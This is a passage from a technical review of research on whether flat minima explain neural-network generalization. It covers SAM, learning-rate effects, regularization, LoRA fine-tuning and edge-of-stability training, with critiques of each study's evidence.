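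a²(d + 1) + h²

Fitting the label requires ah to be 1 or −1, so the sum is at least 2√(d + 1) for any network that fits the data. Both networks can reach this bound, and with d = 30 the trace is then about 22.3 for both. But a network that has memorized 100 examples is right on only 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

This construction fails without a bias term. If a hidden unit outputs zero for an input x because its weighted sum is negative, the sum for −x is positive and the unit is active. It is therefore usually active for half of all possible inputs and can't single out one example.

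Wen and colleagues trained these networks with d = 30 and 100 examples. With bias terms, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalized much worse, and its test performance began to deteriorate after 4,000 epochs. The same thing happened when they replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it.

The result with layer normalization is the most surprising. The simplified version divides the hidden units' outputs for each input by their combined length. Here too, some of the flattest networks only memorize, and the researchers had expected SAM to fail wherever such networks exist. Instead, SAM found a network that generalized almost perfectly, even when they capped the size of the first-layer weights to keep SAM from lowering the trace just by making those weights larger. Since memorizing and generalizing networks can be equally flat, flatness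 can't explain why SAM ended at the generalizing one. Something else about how SAM moves through weight space must have favored it.

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, the grokking study discussed earlier with sequence models, contains a similar construction. In a two-layer ReLU network, a memorizing and a generalizing solution have the same trace, but the generalizing one has smaller weights once the training set is large enough. In the experiments, stronger flatness regularization made generalization start much sooner but didn't reliably produce it. Flatness may therefore speed up learning that something else, such as small weights, makes possible.

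Both constructions refute the claim that the flattest networks always generalize, at least when flatness is measured by the trace. They are much smaller and simpler than practical networks. Wen and colleagues also show that a slight change of architecture can make the flattest networks generalize again, so we can't assume that large networks resemble the failing cases.

### The same network with and without regularization

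In the matched-seed experiment where augmentation made ResNet-18 sharper and more accurate, Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks with weight decay, with SAM, and with SAM plus either weight decay or augmentation. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. Higher values of both sharpness measures mean a sharper network.

| Training | Test accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
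|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.9 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.6 |

The baseline was the flattest and the least accurate, and the most accurate network was the sharpest. The same broad pattern held on CIFAR-100.

But increasing sharpness did not always improve accuracy. Weight decay alone raised the Fisher–Rao norm on all three image datasets without improving ResNet-18's accuracy on any of them. On TinyImageNet, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while slightly lowering the Fisher–Rao norm.

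Varying SAM's radius ρ gave similarly mixed results. At ρ = 0.0025, SAM produced flatter networks than the baseline and raised accuracy to 73.3%. At ρ = 0.25, the networks were far sharper and accuracy reached 83.5%. At ρ = 0.5, accuracy dropped to 62.9%, and the networks no longer fitted the training data well.

SAM made the network sharper here but lowered λmax in the other experiments, where both the sharpness measure and the training were different. The baseline was also the most overconfident network, and confidence lowers both measures. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy on test images, which was 0.186 for the baseline, 0.108 with SAM, and 0.014 with SAM and augmentation. Overconfidence therefore probably explains some of the baseline's flatness.

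Another experiment supports this reading. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the baseline on completely random labels and measured its relative flatness on the original data. It scored 47, which is flatter than the SAM network's 75, even though a network trained on random labels can do no better than guess. As noted earlier, the Hessian of the last layer doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right.

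The matched design rules out differences in initial weights and data order as explanations, but it can't separate regularization's effect on sharpness from its effect on the learned function. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe the causal relationship as unresolved. The baseline accuracy of 72% is also far below the 96% that Deng and Pang got from ResNet-18 with SGD, so the regularizers had unusually large room to improve the model.

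### Rewarding sharpness during training

Another approach is to make networks sharper and see whether they generalize worse. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, first looked at grokking in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic for a million steps. Their relative flatness measure, for which higher values mean a sharper network, stayed high while the network memorized and dropped steeply near the point where it began to generalize.

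To test whether this was more than a coincidence in timing, they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and subtracted a multiple of relative flatness from the training loss so that training rewarded sharpness. With the reward on throughout training, validation accuracy was about 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78% without it, and about 38% on ImageNet-100, compared with 43%. When they removed the reward partway through, accuracy rose sharply, as in grokking. Generalization was delayed in the same way when they fine-tuned two small pretrained language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, on movie-review sentiment.

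Classifiers often group the features of each class tightly together, a pattern known as neural collapse. As a control, Han and colleagues used the same kind of reward to prevent this grouping, and accuracy did not fall. Changing the loss function therefore doesn't necessarily harm a network, which makes the sharpness result more interesting.

However, the reward changes more than sharpness. To keep the computation manageable, Han and colleagues used the upper bound on relative flatness that Opazo later criticized. For one training example it is

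‖W‖² × (1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²) × ‖φ‖²

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, φ is the vector of features entering that layer, and pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. The middle factor measures uncertainty. With two classes, it is 0.5 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 but only 0.02 for 0.99 and 0.01. Rewarding this quantity therefore rewards unsure predictions, while the cross-entropy loss rewards confident correct ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, and to keep training stable they fixed the length of φ at 1 and capped ‖W‖ at 50 on CIFAR-10.

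With ten classes, the uncertainty factor is at most 0.9, so the whole expression can't exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. Just before the researchers removed the reward, the measured value was 2,210, about 98% of the maximum, so the network's predictions must have been close to the most uncertain ones possible. Afterwards, the value fell to 1.9 and accuracy recovered, helped by standard regularization that the researchers added at that point.

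We can't tell from this experiment whether sharpness or forced uncertainty held the networks back. It shows that one way of making a network very sharp hurts generalization, but it doesn't show that good generalization requires flatness. Han and colleagues note that the opposite intervention, pushing networks toward flatter minima by encouraging low relative flatness, does not substantially improve generalization. They attribute this to SGD, which may already find flat enough solutions.

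### Fine-tuning language models toward flat minima

Evidence on language models comes mostly from fine-tuning. In LoRA fine-tuning, a layer's weight matrix is W₀ + sBA, where W₀ is frozen, A and B are small trainable matrices, and s is a constant. Applying SAM to A and B together is awkward because the two perturbations interact and may not produce the change to the full matrix that raises the loss most.

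Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFlat-LoRA*, solve this with a method called Flat-LoRA, which estimates the worst perturbation of the full matrix and converts it into a change of B alone. A faster version, EFlat-LoRA, reuses a running average of earlier perturbations, so each step needs only one gradient. Training GPT-2 Medium took 4.3 hours with LoRA, 9.1 with Flat-LoRA and 4.8 with EFlat-LoRA.

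| Model and task | LoRA | EFlat-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, average over eight language-understanding tasks | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, average over six tasks with few training examples | 80.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium, text generation (BLEU score) | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, text generation (BLEU score) | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, science questions with images | 90.1 | 91.6 |
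| Qwen-VL-Chat, questions about photographs taken by blind people | 50.7 | 51.7 |

The gains are small but mostly consistent, and they are largest when there are few training examples. EFlat-LoRA also beat full fine-tuning, which averaged 88.9 on the eight tasks. For Qwen-VL-Chat, an image-and-text model, the table gives the score for the best of four radii, and the best radius differed between the two tasks. On the science questions, the other three radii scored slightly below ordinary LoRA. Choosing the radius by the final score overstates how well the method would do on a new task.

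Deng and colleagues conclude that generalization in LoRA is closely related to sharpness. But their main comparisons report task scores and no sharpness measurements, so they don't show that the better models were flatter. The gains are good evidence that SAM-style training is useful for fine-tuning. Like SAM's gains on images, they are weaker evidence about flatness, because the perturbation may help for reasons other than flatness.

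### Weighing the two sides

Han and colleagues and Mason-Williams and colleagues got opposite results with nearly the same measure, relative flatness, which is higher for sharper minima. In one experiment, rewarding sharpness raised it to about 2,200 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell. In the other, augmentation raised it to about 2,900, and accuracy rose by more than 16 points. The values aren't strictly comparable, because the networks and formulas differ somewhat. But both interventions made the last layer much sharper, so the accuracy loss in the first experiment probably came from the reward's effect on the predictions.

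This counts against the claim that flatness is necessary for good generalization, at least by these measures. Flatness is not sufficient either. The memorizing networks of Wen and colleagues are as flat as any network that fits the data, and in the fixed-ratio experiments λmax fell without any gain in accuracy.

The evidence against flatness is incomplete. The cleanest interventions concern λmax, which depends on the scale of the weights. The matched-seed experiments use measures that rescaling the weights does not change, but they still depend on the model's confidence. None of these experiments measures sharpness after logit normalization, or sharpness on small groups of examples, which is closer to what SAM reduces. A useful next experiment would repeat the fixed-ratio comparison with these two measures to see whether either changes while test accuracy stays the same.

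## Why the learning rate changes test error, and when flatness goes along with it

If the learning rate affects sharpness and test error separately, the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. The 2/η limit explains the effect on λmax. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the effect on test error, and only some of them should also make a network flatter.

### One cause with two effects

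The table extends the earlier example of a learning-rate sweep with invented test errors for two tasks.

| Learning rate | λmax | Test error, task A | Test error, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 9% | 7% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.04 | 50 | 7% | 9% |

Here the rank correlation τ between sharpness (λmax) and test error is 1 on task A and −1 on task B. The fine-tuned CLIP models gave a result like task B's on unfamiliar images, where sharper minima tended to have lower test error.

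If λmax controls test error on task A, lowering it from 200 to 100 at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 should reduce the error from 9% to about 8%. If the learning rate affects test error only through something other than sharpness, the error should stay at 9%. An error in between would mean that sharpness accounts for part of the effect. The fixed-ratio runs of Kaur and colleagues come close to this test, and their accuracy hardly changed.

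Real learning-rate sweeps give less tidy results. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* includes one that uses SGD with a batch size of 128 to train a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It measures sharpness as the trace of the Hessian after division by the Fisher matrix.

| Learning rate | MNIST sharpness | MNIST test error | CIFAR-10 sharpness | CIFAR-10 test error |
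|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73,102 | 3.2% | 1,176,416 | 28.3% |
| 0.01 | 7,629 | 1.9% | 386,314 | 19.3% |
| 0.05 | 168 | 1.5% | 148,640 | 25.2% |
| 0.1 | 3,668 | 2.3% | 95,287 | 39.1% |

These values give a τ between sharpness and test error of 0.67 on MNIST and −0.33 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, sharpness falls as the learning rate rises, but test error is lowest at 0.01, and the flattest network has the highest test error. The paper attributes the failure at 0.1 to training that did not converge. This fits the common-cause account, since too high a rate can both flatten a network and keep it from learning. Each value comes from a single run. The paper also offers a PAC-Bayes bound as a reason to expect flat networks to do better, but the printed formula has sharpness in the denominator, so the bound falls as sharpness rises.

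### Which patterns a network learns first

One way the learning rate affects test error is by changing what a network learns first. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with an initial rate of either 0.1 or 0.01. The network that started at 0.01 had higher training and validation accuracy until epoch 60, when they cut the rate. Only then did the network that started at 0.1 overtake it. The high rate must therefore have had some benefit that didn't show up in accuracy before the cut.

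Their explanation uses data with two kinds of pattern. A simple classifier can fit the first kind, but the pattern is noisy, so learning it well takes many examples. The second kind consists of a few nearly identical inputs with different labels. Fitting it takes a complicated function but only a few examples. In the informal version of their theorem, 20% of the examples contain only the first kind, 20% only the second, and 60% both.

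1. **High rate at first.** The compact pattern needs a precise arrangement of active and inactive hidden units, and the noise in large steps keeps disturbing it. The network therefore learns only the noisy pattern, from all the examples that contain it, 80% of the total.
2. **After the cut.** The arrangement of active units settles, and the network learns the compact pattern from the 20% of examples that contain nothing else.
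3. **Low rate from the start.** The network learns the compact pattern almost immediately. It then already gets the mixed examples right, so their gradients nearly vanish. Only the 20% of examples with the noisy pattern alone are left to teach it that pattern.

The high-rate network thus learns the noisy pattern from four times as many examples. The full theorem assumes a more extreme mixture. With 100 training examples per input dimension, only about 0.5% contain the noisy pattern alone. That is half an example per dimension, too few for the low-rate network to learn the pattern. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the low-rate network's test error is about ten times that of the high-rate network. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks and adds Gaussian noise to each step in place of small-batch noise.

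To test the idea on images, Li, Wei and Ma added easily memorized 7-by-7-pixel patches to CIFAR-10. About 20% of the images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch, and 64% had both the original image and a patch. A network trained at a low learning rate memorized the patches quickly and reached 70% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 83% for a low-rate network trained on the unmodified dataset. A network that started at a high rate memorized the patches only after the rate was lowered.

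This experiment manipulates the data, so it gives good evidence that a low learning rate can make a network depend on an easily memorized cue. It doesn't establish how much of the usual gain from high rates on ordinary photographs comes from the same effect. Another of their experiments, on unmodified CIFAR-10, is more useful for that question. They trained a network at a low rate and added noise before every activation layer, reducing the noise over time. Validation accuracy rose by 4.72%, so noise can provide some of the benefit without a high learning rate. Their argument doesn't involve curvature, although the added noise may also have made the network flatter.

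### Fewer active features

A high learning rate can also simplify what the network computes. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) studied the phase of training in which large steps make the weights jump between the sides of a valley and the training loss stops falling. The longer this phase lasted, the lower the test error after they cut the rate.

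They explain the benefit by rewriting SGD as full-batch gradient descent with noise in the labels. With two training examples, an SGD step on the first alone equals a full-batch step in which we have moved the first label so that its error doubles and the second label so that its error becomes zero. The size of this noise depends on the errors, so it fades when the loss falls quickly. Large steps keep the loss high, which keeps the noise from fading.

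In simple models, such noise shrinks every weight that the data don't require. In a ReLU network, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues conjecture that it reduces the output's gradients, which pushes each hidden unit toward responding to only a few inputs. They tested this on a 100-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network, by measuring the average share of a layer's units that were distinct and nonzero. Near the output, the share was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. On CIFAR-100, without momentum or augmentation, the test error was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones.

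In a diagonal linear network with 200 inputs, 20 of them relevant, SGD with large steps moved toward the sparse solution, but full-batch gradient descent with large steps generally did not. Even larger steps could also do harm. On a one-dimensional regression task, they simplified the network so much that it no longer fitted all the training points.

On this account, flatness should often accompany lower test error. When the network fits the data perfectly under squared loss, the quantity the noise is supposed to reduce is the Hessian trace, so a long phase of large steps would make the network both flatter and sparser in its features. In the diagonal network, sparse solutions generalize because the true coefficients are sparse. For photographs, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues leave open whether sparser features cause the lower test error or only appear alongside it. Their experiments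 change the step size and its schedule, so they measure the effect of the whole schedule on sparsity and test error.

### A penalty on the gradient

A third route comes from the fact that gradient descent takes steps of finite size. With infinitely small steps, the weights would follow gradient flow, the smooth path of steepest descent. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated how far finite steps depart from this path. To a good approximation, gradient descent with learning rate η follows gradient flow on a modified loss:

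L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

We can check this on the one-weight loss λx²/2 with λ = 2 and η = 0.1, where one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.8. Gradient flow on the original loss for time η multiplies x by e^(−0.2) = 0.819. The modified loss is λx²/2 + ηλ²x²/4, and gradient flow on it for the same time multiplies x by e^(−0.22) = 0.803, which is much closer to the actual step.

The extra term penalizes steep slopes and grows with the learning rate. Barrett and Dherin found that it steers training toward flat minima with low test error. They also added it as an explicit penalty, so they could vary its strength without changing the learning rate. But the full-batch gradient is zero at every minimum, so the term can influence the path to a minimum but can't favor one minimum over another once training has reached one.

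SGD differs from full-batch gradient descent because the gradients of individual batches can stay large at a minimum of the average loss, where only their average has to be zero. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) shows that a step on one batch behaves like descent on that batch's loss plus η/4 times the squared length of that batch's gradient. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives a modified loss for a whole epoch, whose minima can differ from those of the full-batch version. The penalty on batch gradients can therefore push SGD from one minimum to another, an effect that gradient descent lacks.

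This doesn't carry over to Adam. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), the corresponding term for Adam and RMSProp involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and it typically works against reducing that sum.

### When SGD makes a network sharper

The penalty acts on gradients, and small gradients don't guarantee low curvature. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) works this out exactly for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. The labels come from a linear rule plus noise, and the loss is squared error. At a minimum, the remaining output errors are the label noise.

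The Hessian trace is the sum of the squared lengths of the outputs' gradients. The fluctuation, which SGD reduces, is the sum of the same squared lengths, each multiplied by the variance of the noise in that output. If all outputs are equally noisy, the two sums are proportional and SGD moves to the flattest minimum. Otherwise SGD can end up at a minimum where an output with little noise has large gradients, since these add almost nothing to the fluctuation.

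For example, take two independent inputs with variance 1, and let each output reproduce its own input. The first layer multiplies the inputs by 1/a and 1/b, and the second multiplies the results by a and b. The network computes the same function for any a and b. The trace is 2(a² + b²) + 2(1/a² + 1/b²), which is smallest, at 8, when both are 1. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in the first output and σ in the second, the fluctuation is

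2a² + 2σ²b² + (1 + σ²)(1/a² + 1/b²)

At σ = 0.1 this is smallest when a² is about 0.71 and b² is about 7.1, so b grows well beyond its value at the flattest minimum. The table gives the trace at the minimum with the smallest fluctuation.

| σ in the second output | Trace selected by SGD | Multiple of the smallest trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 18.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 145.7 | 18.2 |

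Xu and colleagues also trained fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers, and found that sharpness rose as they made the label noise more uneven. When they switched the linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpening stopped. Because they controlled both the noise and the algorithm, the experiments show that uneven label noise can make SGD sharpen a network. Xu and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may operate in language models, because words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns.

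The result concerns sharpness rather than test error. In the linear model, if the training inputs cover every direction, all the minima compute the same function and have the same test error, however sharp they are. The theory also covers only the leading effect of a small learning rate. Xu and colleagues note that their theory doesn't explain the edge of stability, and that much larger rates could suppress the sharpening.

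### Leaving sharp valleys early in training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST using SGD with a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. At various points in training, they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without batch noise to move it elsewhere, the copy settled in the valley SGD had reached.

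Copies that left SGD later ended in flatter places with lower test loss. Yang and colleagues measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. On average over 20 repeats, the trend held up to a certain time, after which the endpoints were nearly the same. To locate that time, they compared which test images the copies got wrong. If two copies each misclassify 100 images and share 80 of them, the overlap is 80 shared errors out of 120 distinct ones, or 0.67. Once the overlap stays high for all later copies, SGD has settled into one valley, which they call freezing.

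They explain the trend with a model of two valleys, one flat and one sharp. SGD's noise is stronger where the curvature is higher, so the weights leave the sharp valley more easily. As training goes on, both valleys flatten and the barrier between them rises, until the weights freeze in one valley. At any fixed stage, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flat valley, because the weights leave that valley more often too. But stronger noise also delays freezing until the flat valley has a larger advantage. This second effect is larger, so stronger noise makes the weights more likely to end up in the flat valley. In the experiments, final flatness and the freezing time, measured as steps times learning rate, both rose with η/M, where M is the batch size.

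Each copy shares its history with the SGD run up to the branch, and all of them train for the same total number of steps, so the time spent under SGD caused the differences in both flatness and test loss. Because it affected both, the experiment can't show that flatness caused the lower loss. Yang and colleagues also attribute part of the flattening during the full-batch phase to ReLU rescaling, which doesn't change the function the network computes.

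The evidence on test error is weaker. Test accuracy varied little across settings. The best accuracy among 20 runs improved with stronger noise, but stronger noise also spread the final networks more widely, and a wider spread tends to raise the best of 20 even if the average stays the same.

Xu and colleagues study how SGD with a small learning rate drifts among connected minima when the labels remain noisy, whereas Yang and colleagues study how it jumps between separate valleys early in training, on digits whose labels are nearly all correct. In both papers, the noise in SGD determines where training ends, and whether that place is flat depends on the data.

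### Flat minima that fail on longer sequences

A large learning rate can also make a network both flatter and worse at generalizing. In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) studied whether linear recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can handle sequences longer than those they were trained on. At each step, the network multiplies its internal state by a matrix W₁ and adds the new item multiplied by W₂. It then multiplies the state by W₃ to predict the next item.

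The state is so large that every minimum of the training loss gives the same predictions up to the training length. Beyond that length, their predictions can differ by any amount. In the simplest case, the network's weights are single numbers and it is trained on sequences that require one prediction. Training fixes the product w₃w₂ and leaves w₁ free. The influence of an old input fades if w₁ is 0.9, but grows about 13,800-fold over 100 steps if w₁ is 1.1.

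The actual networks had 128 state dimensions and trained on 16,384 sequences requiring 4, 8 or 16 predictions. All runs started from the same weights, used full-batch gradient descent and continued until the training loss matched the best possible value to machine precision. Kamber and Parhi then tested them on sequences 10,000 items long.

Runs at learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017 stayed below the edge of stability and came close to the best possible predictor. Every run that reached the edge of stability failed beyond the training length, although it ended at a flatter minimum. Among those runs, higher learning rates led to worse performance and a larger spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W₁ that affect the predictions. A spectral radius above 1 makes errors grow exponentially with length.

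This design isolates the effect of the learning rate unusually well, because the starting weights, data, training loss and behavior within the training length are all the same, and there is no batch noise. Sharpness itself can't be what breaks the networks, because rescaling W₂ against W₃ can make any of these minima arbitrarily sharp without changing a prediction. But the flatness limit may still steer training toward bad values of W₁. Kamber and Parhi conjecture, but have not proved, that the flattest minimum available for a given spectral radius gets no sharper as the radius grows. If so, a higher learning rate would rule out the small radii first.

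The models are small and linear, and the data come from a simple linear system. Kamber and Parhi cite work by Anil and colleagues in which high learning rates helped transformers with longer sequences, so the harm may be specific to recurrent networks.

### Reaching the flattest region too soon

In *Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the problem arises before the network has learned anything. The method searches for the largest step size at which gradient descent still converges. At each update, it repeatedly doubles or halves the step until the loss just stays under a reference value, which may be higher than the current loss. The loss can therefore rise for a while, and training runs at the edge of stability from the start. The experiments used six architectures and 5,000 images from each of four datasets.

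In many runs λmax fell to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes, and Galli and colleagues proved that it can't go lower. If the loss is the squared error averaged over the K outputs and the last layer has a bias for each output, raising one bias raises its output by the same amount, so the curvature in that direction is always 2/K, whatever the other weights are. λmax is the largest eigenvalue, so it can't be smaller than the curvature in any direction. The minimum is 0.2 for 10 classes and 0.02 for 100.

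Runs that hit this floor within about 100 steps got stuck at the accuracy of random guessing. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the units output approximately zero. The gradients of the hidden layers were tiny, so only the biases were still learning. With 10 classes, the loss stayed at about 0.09, which is what a network gets by outputting 0.1 for every class. The Hessian had both positive and negative eigenvalues, so these points were saddles, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Runs that came close to 2/K only later, after about 1,200 steps, often reached a low training loss and high test accuracy.

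Their remedy relies on λmax hovering near 2/η. A step size of K would push λmax down to 2/K, so they cap the step size just below K, which lets training pass through slightly sharper regions. With a 34-layer residual network on the SVHN house-number dataset, capping the step size avoided the floor and improved test accuracy.

Capping the step changes the size of every later update as well as the sharpness, so the comparison doesn't isolate sharpness as the cause of the stall. Inactive units may explain both the stall and the flatness, because a network whose hidden layers output zero has little curvature except in its biases. Galli and colleagues don't yet know what drives training into these regions, and they say that larger experiments would be needed to confirm the gains in test accuracy. The stalled networks never fitted their training data, so they don't contradict a hypothesis about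 minima, but they show that low sharpness during training is not a reliable sign of a well-chosen learning rate.
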